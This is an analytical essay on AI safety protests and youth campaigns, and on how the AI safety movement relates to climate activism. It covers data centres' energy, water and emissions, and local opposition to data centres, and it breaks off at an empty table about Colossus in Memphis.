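The San Francisco marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI to ask the companies' leaders for a conditional pause. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put attendance in the dozens, while *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026) put it at about 200. According to Futurism, Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike in 2025, called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

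PauseAI called its November march its largest yet. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about a thousand people, most of them young, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only hundreds. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that the placards included "Stop AI before it stops us", so some marchers had wider fears than those in the official invitation.

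Even the largest of these marches was tiny compared with the million people in Central Park, and small compared with PauseAI UK's new support. If "tens of thousands" of September sign-ups means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of them marched in November, even if everyone at the march had signed up. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) is about a similar gap between worry and turnout in Germany. Few people who worry about AI will do anything as drastic as Benjamin Schmidt, a German activist who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

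A few activists have gone further than marching. Members of Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, protested repeatedly at OpenAI's headquarters and faced a criminal trial. KQED reported that in late 2025 police arrested one of them, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away. He had previously gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic for 30 days. A month before the arrest, the group made national headlines when a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a theatre.

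Anthropic became the main target again in November 2026. Protesters, including AI researchers, gathered at its headquarters on the 19th, the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). A few days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there that reached its tenth day on 2 December. Callender wants the company to stop work on self-improving AI, stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports eight conditions in all, any one of which would end the strike.

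Most of the movement avoids such methods. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Outsiders may wonder why people who expect a catastrophe only hold signs. One good reason, suggested by the climate experiments, is that drastic measures can make the public dislike the people who use them.

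### What the protests can be expected to change

No published study appears to have measured whether any AI protest changed public opinion. Evidence from climate campaigns gives some idea of what to expect, provided that attention, support for the cause and policy change are treated as separate outcomes.

The most likely benefit of protest is attention. XR became known to half the country within weeks, and news about protests made people more likely to name the environment as a problem. But XR did so by closing roads for ten days with thousands of people, and a march of a few hundred is much easier for journalists and passers-by to ignore. So far, events have helped AI campaigners more than their own protests have. Foot attributes PauseAI UK's surge in September, two months before the march, to rogue agents and warnings of extinction.

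A hunger strike can attract reporters to a single person, as Callender's did. None of the climate experiments tested hunger strikes. The public may judge them less harshly than blockades because they inconvenience nobody else, but some people may see only a troubled person who needs help. Callender's eight conditions also take longer to explain than Forsberg's one demand, and a company is very unlikely to meet the most ambitious of them.

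Support for the cause is harder to win. The climate studies found small gains in support or none, though people who disliked the protesters mostly did not turn against climate policy. Dislike of protesters might do more harm to the cause with AI. Many people already had firm views on the climate before the road blockades, but someone who first hears about extinction from AI through news of an arrest may judge the idea by the person arrested. Blockading a company instead of a public road may not help. In the 2025 experiments, people were just as critical of activists who targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters as of those who targeted a shopping centre.

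No policy change can yet be traced to an AI protest, and Anthropic has kept developing new models since Reichstadter's hunger strike. But protest might matter more when the public already agrees with it. Kenward and Brick cite US research in which environmental protest was associated with more national environmental laws, especially when public opinion was favourable. Most Americans and Britons already want stricter rules for AI, so protesters may achieve more by showing politicians that voters care than by trying to convert people who disagree.

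The best tactic may also differ between the United States and Britain. Congress could debate a strong AI bill in early 2027, and disruption tends to backfire when a cause seems to be advancing through ordinary politics. In Britain, where the government has refused to support Sobel's bill, a blockade would be easier to justify to the public.

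## Mobilising young people

While Extinction Rebellion was blocking London's roads in 2019, pupils in many countries, most of them too young to vote, were building a much larger climate movement through school strikes. Young people will also live longest with the effects of AI, but the youth groups now campaigning on it work quite differently from the school strikers who inspired some of them.

### How Fridays for Future grew

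In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat outside the Swedish parliament with a sign announcing a school strike for the climate. She missed three weeks of lessons before Sweden's general election, then kept striking every Friday. Pupils elsewhere copied her, and the movement became known as Fridays for Future. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 50,000 people had protested in some 50 places in Germany by late January 2019, and that an estimated 300,000 Germans joined the first global strike on 15 March. Organisers claimed more than six million participants worldwide that September.

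School strikes were easy to repeat. Pupils needed no money or expertise to skip lessons, and those who missed one Friday could join the next. Schools already connected pupils, who saw their friends every day and noticed who went, and German groups organised through local WhatsApp chats. The strikers made a simple moral claim that adults were making decisions that would harm people who had no vote. Truancy also made good news stories, especially when politicians objected, as the British prime minister's office did in February 2019 when it complained that strikers were wasting lesson time.

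A clear moral claim was not enough by itself to start a mass movement. Students had also called a climate strike in 2015, for the first day of the UN's Paris conference. Organisers claimed 50,000 participants, but no mass movement followed. That strike was not repeated weekly, did not have Thunberg, and came before the hot summer of 2018, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence, took Thunberg's rise as proof that a single teenager with a placard can start a movement, and hoped for something similar on AI. Her example shows that this is possible, but not that it is likely. Pupils who worry about AI also lack a form of protest as obvious as the school strike, since nobody would notice if they stayed off chatbots every Friday.

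### What the strikes changed

Between 2000 and 2018, about 4% of Germans named environmental protection as one of the country's most pressing issues. During 2019 the share rose from about 10% to almost 60%. The strikes were probably not the only cause, since Germany had just had a severe drought.

Fabel and colleagues tested whether the strikes also changed how adults voted. They combined records of nearly 4,000 protests with mobile phone data on travel between German counties, and treated unusually heavy travel to a protest's location as a sign of participation. In counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Green Party's vote share rose by 0.76 percentage points more from one election to the next. The party's average share was 15.4%, so this is a relative increase of about 5%, not the 0.5% that the paper gives.

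Counties with many strikers might have been moving towards the Greens anyway, so Fabel and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of the strikes. Rain on 15 March 2019 kept some people away from the first global strike, and participation in the wetter counties stayed lower afterwards. One day's rain has no obvious connection with politics, so if those counties later swung less to the Greens, the smaller strikes are a likely reason. This method gave a gain of 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.85. A more standard version of the calculation gave 2.3 points, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 4.8. The strikes probably won the Greens some votes, though the number is uncertain. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reports that the strikes accounted for about 7% of the party's gains between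 2019 and 2021.

Most of these votes came from adults who switched parties. In a survey of 76,563 people, voting intentions were related to local protest only among parents whose children were about the right age to strike. Children may therefore have persuaded their parents, although the researchers could not check whether those children had taken part. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, Green members of parliament were 18% more likely to post about the climate, and local newspapers carried 9% more about it.

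The effect on policy is less clear. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* points out that Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021, after the protests, that the government's climate policies were insufficient. The government then moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The movement's activists clearly contributed, since Luisa Neubauer, its best-known German organiser, was among the young people who brought the case, but the ruling is better evidence for lawsuits than for strikes. The movement influenced city governments most where local conditions favoured climate policy but the city had not yet taken a lead, and least where residents were older and poorer and the far right was stronger.

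Fridays for Future did not keep drawing large crowds. *Five years of ‘Fridays for Future’* (Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes dwindling participation during the pandemic, when schools were closed and pupils could not skip class to strike. About 20,000 people joined the Berlin strike before the 2021 election. Police estimated 2,000 to 3,000 at the Berlin protest before the snap election of February 2025, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*.

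Young voters also moved away from the Greens. In the European election of June 2024, 11% of Germans aged 16 to 24 voted for them, about 23 percentage points fewer than in 2019, while 16% chose the far-right AfD (DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* (2024)). The Greens were in government by then, so some of these voters may have been rejecting the government rather than climate policy. A campaign that wins over young voters may not win over the next group five years later. But some former strikers have stayed in politics, and according to The Loop, more are likely to reach positions of power.

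### Youth campaigns on AI

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in California in 2020, when she was 15. She had just joined a successful campaign against using an algorithm to set bail terms, which critics considered racially biased. The Star's *'Adults have failed'* (2021) described her as wanting to do for digital rights what Thunberg's movement had done for the climate. The Hindu reported that by 2023 her group had close to 900 active members in 30 countries. In 2024 Encode published demands for 2030 on subjects such as deepfakes and young people's jobs, which Semafor described in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*.

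Encode has since moved away from relying on student volunteers. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur said it had been exciting to get so many people to call their members of Congress, but very hard to turn the work of unpaid students into political results. She also thought people's views on AI varied too much for her to claim to speak for them all. Encode now lists a team of ten and works with groups that already have a stake in AI policy, including conservative family organisations, musicians, and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths.

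Revanur's experience is only weak evidence against youth movements. Nine hundred members in 30 countries is an average of 30 per country, too few to worry most legislators. Encode also wanted particular bills to pass, whereas the school strikers mainly won attention and votes. A student network might do better now that AI is in the news every week, or it might run into the same problem even with more members.

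The smaller, professional Encode has had considerable success. It formally sponsored California's SB 53, and says it helped pass the New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and a federal law against deepfake pornography. It also says it secured a provision requiring a deliberate act by the president for any nuclear launch. Other groups worked on the same laws. Revanur acknowledges that SB 53's supporters had to give up compulsory outside audits, and that the bill "wasn't an against-all-odds victory", because new AI models had already made California's legislators anxious.

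Her own reasons for campaigning changed too. In 2020 she feared that governments would hand decisions to AI systems that were not good enough. Friends argued that future systems could be dangerously capable, but she was not persuaded until she used ChatGPT every day at university. Encode now warns of bioweapons and loss of control alongside harm to children.

Another youth-led AI safety group combined the two kinds of risk in October 2026. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists its top goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people against digital fakes, and having products designed to help and protect their users. Letting states pass their own laws serves both causes, as does the petition against overriding state AI laws. Congress would strain such an alliance if it offered strict rules on children's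 chatbots in return for overriding state laws on catastrophic risk.

Youth groups sometimes emphasise catastrophic risk more than the safety of young users. In September 2026 Encode and Design It For Us signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The letter gives "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" as the reason, and mentions children's safety with chatbots only near the end, among other measures. Design It For Us began as a youth-led coalition for a safer internet, and its earlier AI platform was meant to guard against disinformation in the 2024 election, as The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024* reported. Its signature suggests that a group can start with present harms and later take up catastrophic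 risk, as Encode did.

Both groups face questions about whom they represent and about their politics. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) attacked Encode's work in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah over its staff's and funders' connections. A youth assembly is one way to find out what young people want. Canada's Gen(Z)AI brought together 100 people in four cities over seven months and consulted thousands online before making recommendations (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online Harms Governance in Canada* (2026)). An assembly can give a campaign a better claim to speak for young people, but it puts much less pressure on a government than a strike does.

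### What young people think about AI

British students view AI more favourably than the general public does, but they are just as worried about jobs. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) includes separate surveys of 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students. Among students, 43% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the general public. The table shows their views on work.

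| View | General public | Aged 16–29 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| AI is likely to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | 56% | 57% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% |
| Don't know whether it will cause unrest | 31% | 20% | 10% |

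A much larger share of students than of the public said they expected civil unrest, partly because fewer students answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, 38% of students and 32% of the public expected unrest. The remaining gap could be because many students will soon be applying for the entry-level jobs that AI is expected to affect first.

Young women are more sceptical of AI than young men. 38% of female students thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 58% of male students. Young women were also the most prominent figures in Fridays for Future, so a campaign on AI risk might find its first organisers among them.

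Heavy personal use of AI could weaken a youth campaign. A student who writes essays with a chatbot may not want to lose it, or may fear looking like a hypocrite at a protest. Heavy use could also help, because people who work with AI every day see how fast it improves and where it fails. Both effects are conjecture. Revanur's change of mind is consistent with the second effect, but she was already campaigning on AI when ChatGPT came out. The students' positive views don't settle the matter either, since liking AI may lead people to use it more, rather than use leading them to like it.

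Campaigners can reduce the first problem by stating their demands clearly. A student can keep using today's chatbots while demanding audits of new ones, or even a halt to more powerful systems. School strikers were similarly accused of hypocrisy for using phones and taking buses, but they wanted governments to change energy policy, which pupils could not do by changing their own habits.

### Is it wrong to frighten the young?

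Laiba Rehman put her astrophysics studies at the University of Leicester on hold to try to prevent human extinction, which she thinks AI could cause within two years. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she told Huck for its article *The people fighting back against an AI future*. She volunteers for PauseAI, handing out leaflets and giving talks, and helped organise an emergency protest.

Nobody can tell from one interview whether campaigning has eased or worsened her distress, but her case illustrates an ethical objection to alarming messages. Young people have little power over AI policy, so a frightened teenager may suffer without making anyone safer. Some are also too young to judge how much experts disagree. The evidence from Germany strengthens the objection, because if children persuade their parents, campaigners have something to gain by frightening children.

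Much of the relevant research is about climate change. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Three quarters thought the future was frightening.

These averages hide large differences between countries. About 74% of young people in India and the Philippines said their feelings affected their daily lives, compared with 28% in the UK and 26% in the US. Indians and Filipinos have more direct experience of deadly heat and storms, so their distress cannot come only from campaigns. The survey relied on self-reports rather than diagnoses, and because it questioned each person only once, it cannot show what caused their distress. Many young people in richer countries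 also report harm. In a 2023 survey of nearly 16,000 young Americans by Lewandowski and colleagues, 38% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives.

Hickman and colleagues also found more distress among people who thought their governments were failing to respond. This correlation could mean that official inaction, rather than honest warnings, upsets young people, as some campaigners might conclude. It could also be that people who are already distressed judge their governments more harshly.

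Climate anxiety is linked more consistently to poor mental health than to action. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied more than 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. People with more climate anxiety had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of those countries. They did more for the environment in 24, but were more involved in activism in only 12. Since these are correlations, activism may also make people anxious by exposing them to more bad news.

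Experiments give a better idea of what frightening messages do. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages did the most to get people to share information on social media. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several got them to do less. Most participants were adults, so teenagers might react differently. Still, a campaign that judges its warnings by how often people share them could easily overestimate how much they help.

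Campaigners can reply that they should pair an honest warning with something useful to do. They can add that silence would not protect teenagers who already see alarming claims about AI online, and might leave them to face those claims alone. Some evidence supports this reply. In a meta-analysis of studies mostly about health, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found that frightening messages worked better when they told people how to avoid the danger. Among 284 American students, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression in those who took little collective action, but not in those who took a lot. The link did not depend on how much individual action, such as recycling, the students took.

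However, the students chose whether to join in, and depression may have kept some from doing so. The best exercise in the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues increased advocacy, but that doesn't show that it relieved distress. A group may help its members mainly through friendship, in which case sending a frightened 16-year-old a link to an online petition would do little to help.

It is also harder to give useful advice about AI than about health, because a smoker who quits lowers her own risk, while a pupil who writes to her representative barely changes the chance of a catastrophe. If an organiser promises her that the letter will make a difference, she may feel more helpless when nothing happens. It would be more honest to offer her a task with a visible result, such as getting her school to adopt rules on AI companions or a local politician to answer a question in public.

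Organisers also have a duty to tell young volunteers that experts disagree widely about whether AI will cause a catastrophe and, if so, when. A student who leaves university because she expects the world to end in two years will suffer most of the consequences if it doesn't. Telling her about that disagreement might lose the campaign a full-time volunteer, but she could still help at weekends and finish her degree.

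## Where AI safety campaigns and climate activism conflict and cooperate

AI safety campaigns and climate activism compete for the time of activists and organisations. When Extinction Rebellion marched against AI in December 2026, its members used a day they could have spent confronting an oil company. The two movements also disagree about what is wrong with AI, whether warnings of extinction help the companies that build it, and whether AI will raise or lower greenhouse gas emissions. But they are on the same side in many American towns where residents are trying to stop data centres.

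### Competition for attention and money

The finite pool of worry is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry crowds out an old one. The psychologist Elke Weber brought it into climate research in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), citing a study of Argentine farmers. As the farmers grew more concerned about the climate, they became less concerned about political risks, even though those had not changed. If AI and the climate draw on the same pool, a successful campaign about one reduces concern about the other.

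Studies disagree about whether recessions make people less concerned about climate change. *Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2011) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". They also became less likely to say that global warming was happening. *Public opinion on climate change* (Mildenberger and Leiserowitz, 2017) followed individual Americans through the downturn after 2008 and found little sign that a worse local economy had changed their minds. It suggested that signals from political leaders better explained the changes in opinion.

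The pandemic was a cleaner test of whether a new worry displaces an old one, because a frightening threat reached almost everyone at once. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about the climate had fallen. This is more striking because the first survey took place in the month of Extinction Rebellion's largest road blockades, when concern might have been unusually high.

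Weber later helped test the idea in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which found that people who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. The pandemic still drew attention away from climate change. People can apparently take on another worry, but they have only so much time to read and talk about their worries.

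Nobody appears to have tracked worry about both AI and the climate in the same people. The pandemic studies suggest that AI will compete with the climate for headlines more than for concern. It may also compete for salience, because when a pollster asks for the country's three most important issues, AI can enter someone's list only by replacing another issue.

The Climate Emergency Fund's grants for work on data centres and AI may have left less money for other climate groups. But stopping a gas-powered data centre is also climate work. Some donors may also give to the fund because it now works on AI, and a donor who cares only about losing control of AI would probably not have paid for a campaign against coal.

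### What each side thinks is wrong with AI

Greenpeace objects to how companies are building AI. *The energy and environmental impact of AI and how it undermines democracy* (Leman, 2026), published on Greenpeace's website, argues that the rapid growth of AI is not progress if it worsens pollution, the exploitation of resources and threats to democracy. In Greenpeace's view, a few companies collect the profit and power while everyone else suffers the environmental and social harm. It sides with people who are resisting this from Ireland to New Jersey.

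Other environmentalists attribute even the larger dangers of AI to corporate power. *AI and Ecocivilization* (2026), published on the Post Carbon Institute's website Resilience, treats the danger as an extension of the disruption that large technology companies already cause. People with this view would try to break up or restrain the companies, and might see technical work on controlling AI as irrelevant.

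Bill McKibben, who has written about climate change since the 1980s and founded Third Act, a group for older activists, accepts more of the AI safety movement's argument. In *A human environmentalism* (McKibben, 2026), he calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced. But he also takes seriously the people in AI companies who think their work could kill most or all of humanity, and considers their concern a good reason to "pull the plug on this technology, to the extent we still can". His other objections include pollution, electricity use and lost jobs.

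In *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, McKibben (2026) adds an objection that neither movement usually puts first. He thinks AI takes away much of the meaning of being human, because people define themselves by struggling against their limits. For example, chatbots now imitate New Yorker cartoons, complete with a real cartoonist's signature, but he argues that the value of cartoons lies in people making them. He concludes that people must make the technology serve humanity or contain it, if they still can.

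AI safety campaigners are often enthusiastic about technology. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who interrupted her degree, once studied biology in the hope of extending human life. According to Huck, she sees AI's potential but fears that people will fail to put safeguards in place. PauseAI wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) until effective regulation exists. ControlAI accepts specialised AI but opposes superintelligence.

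These diagnoses can be far apart. Suppose one company trains the most powerful model in history on solar power, uses no drinking water and pays its neighbours generously, while another runs an ordinary chatbot on gas turbines beside a school. PauseAI would worry far more about the first company, while most climate groups would start with the second. Greenpeace might still object to the first company's corporate power, but its environmental complaint would be much weaker.

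AI safety campaigners share climate activists' criticism of corporate power, because they blame competition between companies for reckless AI development. But they do not think better owners would solve the problem, since a public laboratory with excellent intentions could also build a system it couldn't control.

### Do warnings of extinction help the industry?

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, resigned in September 2026, and several executives then said they were willing to slow down. Some people still suspected a publicity stunt. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) explains this suspicion by noting that the power to destroy is still a kind of power and excites many people.

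Rebecca Solnit, an essayist who has long written about the climate, also reports what her climate associates said that week. They saw no need to wonder whether AI might one day destroy the world, because companies were already burning huge amounts of fossil fuel to run it. This resembles the distraction hypothesis, but their point was about priorities and would hold even if every warning of extinction were sincere.

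McKibben (2026) drew a different lesson from the same events. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, he thinks people should not dismiss them, because nothing comparable has happened in forty years of climate campaigning. Oil companies spent much of that time playing down the danger of their product, so climate activists' experience of corporate deceit is a reason to check what AI companies say, but it does not show that those companies exaggerate danger. One way to check is to see whether executives support binding limits on their own next models, which would require them to give something up.

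McKibben credits this "opening" to residents who have fought data centres and to "a few kids in the AI industry". The timing better supports the second explanation, since the executives spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, whereas opposition to data centres had been growing for more than a year. That opposition may still have made executives more anxious about public anger.

### How large is AI's environmental footprint?

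In 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published new estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A United Nations University institute also published new estimates that year, which Reuters summarises in *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026). *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* (Das, 2026) reports a much lower estimate of water use from the consultancy Rystad Energy. All the figures cover data centres as a whole, including those that store photos or process payments.

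| Worldwide total for data centres | 2025 | Projection | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh | 950 TWh in 2030 | IEA |
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh in 2030 | UN University (Reuters) |
| Carbon dioxide | about 175 million tonnes | about 350 million tonnes in 2035 | IEA |
| Carbon dioxide | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes in 2030 | UN University (Reuters) |
| Water, including power generation | 4,500 billion litres | 9,300 billion litres in 2030 | UN University (Reuters) |
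| Water, mainly for cooling | 222 billion litres | 644 billion litres in 2030 | Rystad (Das) |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The UN researchers attribute a fifth of data centres' electricity use to AI, or about 0.3% of the world total. In 2030, data centres should use around 3% of the world's electricity, with AI accounting for 40% of their use.

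These shares are small but growing fast. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while total demand grew by 3%. They accounted for about a twelfth of the year's increase. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). A campaigner who calls AI the main cause of rising electricity demand worldwide is therefore wrong, although the claim may be true of a particular region.

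The two carbon projections differ partly in their assumptions about power stations. The UN figures imply 0.42 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in both years, so they don't allow for electricity becoming cleaner. The IEA expects emissions to double by 2035, when they would make up about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

A newer forecast suggests that the IEA's emissions total may be too low. McKibben quotes a September 2026 Bloomberg report that data centres will burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day by 2035, more than twice the amount forecast the previous December. Burning it would release roughly 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That would leave only about 50 million tonnes of the IEA's total for the coal and gas that already power data centres.

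The estimates for water differ by a factor of twenty because Rystad's figure covers only cooling. The UN figure also includes the water that power stations use, according to UN India's *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate*. Counting that water gives hydropower a large water footprint. Brazil's grid has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average but consumes 29 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with three to six litres for the grids of Hong Kong and Australia, which rely more on fossil fuels, according to The Free Press Journal. A company that moved its servers to Brazil could therefore cut its emissions but increase its water footprint.

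Comparisons can make the same quantity look huge or trivial. The UN researchers equate data centres' water use in 2025 with the minimum needs of more than 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, at about 20 litres per person per day. The same amount is about 0.1% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide each year. Neither comparison shows whether a particular town's aquifer can supply a cooling system. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN study, says that AI will not exhaust the world's water or electricity, but that badly planned data centres could strain supplies in specific places.

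Electricity bills depend on local conditions too. The IEA expects a new data centre to raise prices where supply is tight, but the centre could lower them where power stations have spare capacity, because more customers would share the fixed costs. Local air pollution can also be severe when a company generates its own power. Solnit cites plans for an Amazon data centre in Pecos County, Texas, with 35 gas turbines and 7.65 gigawatts of capacity. At full power all year, the turbines would generate about 67 TWh, a seventh of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. They would probably run below full power, since the IEA estimates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

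Personal use is a poor target for a campaign about these burdens. The IEA calculates that if AI answered every conventional internet search with a short text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' present consumption. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple answer. Still, a pupil who stops asking a chatbot about homework saves almost no energy, while choosing to power a data centre with gas can add emissions for decades.

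### Will AI raise or lower emissions overall?

AI can also save energy, for instance by adjusting factory equipment or helping a grid carry more power. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy consumers use worldwide. That is almost four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to consume in 2030.

The saving is a possibility rather than a forecast, because it depends on companies and governments removing barriers such as poor data and a lack of digital skills. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that this is happening too slowly. AI could also speed up economic growth, which the IEA estimates would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. A 1% rise would leave most of the saving intact, but a 4% rise could wipe it out. The effect on emissions also depends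 on how much of the energy is clean, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI will help or harm the climate overall.

Solnit rejects the argument that AI will make up for its emissions by producing climate solutions. She writes that the world already has the solutions it needs and only has to act on them. She is right that governments can build wind farms and replace gas boilers without waiting for a more intelligent model, but software that gets more out of existing power lines could still make these projects cheaper.

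This dispute need not divide climate groups from AI safety groups. The savings the IEA counts come from existing, mostly specialised uses of AI, so many of them are possible without superintelligence. AI safety campaigners do disagree with people who expect a far more capable AI to invent cheap clean energy, and who therefore have a climate reason to speed up AI. The campaigners would answer that the gamble is too dangerous even if the invention is possible.

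### What environmental messages do to opinion

The 2025 US experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes closest to studying the two subjects together. Its negative text, which compared AI's energy use with that of whole countries, lowered people's belief that AI would benefit the environment and had other effects, most of them modest.

| Outcome | Effect of the negative text | Strength of the evidence |
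|---|---|---|
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 points | Strong |
| Expectation that AI will benefit humanity | −10.5 points | Strong |
| Support for environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 points | Borderline |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 points | Weak |
| Preference for an ordinary thermostat over one with AI | No clear effect | – |

Support for environmental rules was already fairly high, averaging 42 in the control group on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-sided test, which gave P = 0.027. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for subsidies disappeared when the researchers left out adjustments for traits such as age and earlier use of AI.

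The fall in expectations for humanity is the result most relevant to a possible alliance. A text about energy made people more pessimistic about AI in general. If people have a finite pool of worry, and concern about AI's emissions displaced concern about its other effects, the text should have had the opposite effect. But the experiment did not ask about extinction or loss of control, and it did not measure worry about climate change, so it cannot show whether that worry rose or fell.

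The environmental message was also better at putting people off AI than at winning support for rules. But in the British trial, which gave people a petition to sign, environmental harms ranked highest for willingness to act, so campaigners who talk about these harms should probably include a political request.

### The fight over data centres

Local opposition to data centres gives the two movements their main chance to work together. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that the number of opposition groups in the United States had doubled to 833, in 49 states. Many members of these groups belong to neither movement and complain about noise, water, land and electricity bills.

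The usual figures for blocked data center projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter count at 45 projects worth $68 billion. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter.

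These numbers do not show a steady rise. The second-quarter total was about half the first-quarter total, and the third-quarter figure isn't comparable because it seems to cover only cancellations. A few very large projects can also make up most of the dollar value. More importantly, "blocked or delayed" covers both a project that a council has stopped for good and one that will open six months late.

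Opponents of data centres now seek general rules as well as fighting individual buildings. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine's proposal failed by one vote in the House. New York has since launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida that are acting before a developer has proposed a project. Many want time to write rules on land, water and electricity.

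Climate groups have a particular reason to oppose data centres. Gas companies count on the centres for new demand, McKibben writes, as the world turns away from other uses of fossil fuels. When Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed limits on data centres in September, the trade association for the state's shale gas producers complained that he was sending "the wrong message". McKibben says Third Act and its political arm have joined the resistance "in place after place". He also thinks commentators have overlooked another motive, the chance to stand up to billionaires who have staked their future on AI.

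### Memphis, and what would slow frontier AI

McKibben credits Justin Pearson, a state representative in Tennessee, with helping to start this resistance by fighting Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis. Musk's company xAI opened the site, called Colossus, in 2024 to train its Grok models. Before it had permits, it brought in gas turbines near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already suffered from industrial pollution. Residents and civil rights groups objected, but in July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines. For its second data centre in Memphis, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

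Colossus is a useful case because, unlike many data centres, it trains frontier models. The table lists demands that opponents of such a site could make, from most local to most general.

| Demand | What neighbours would gain | Likely effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
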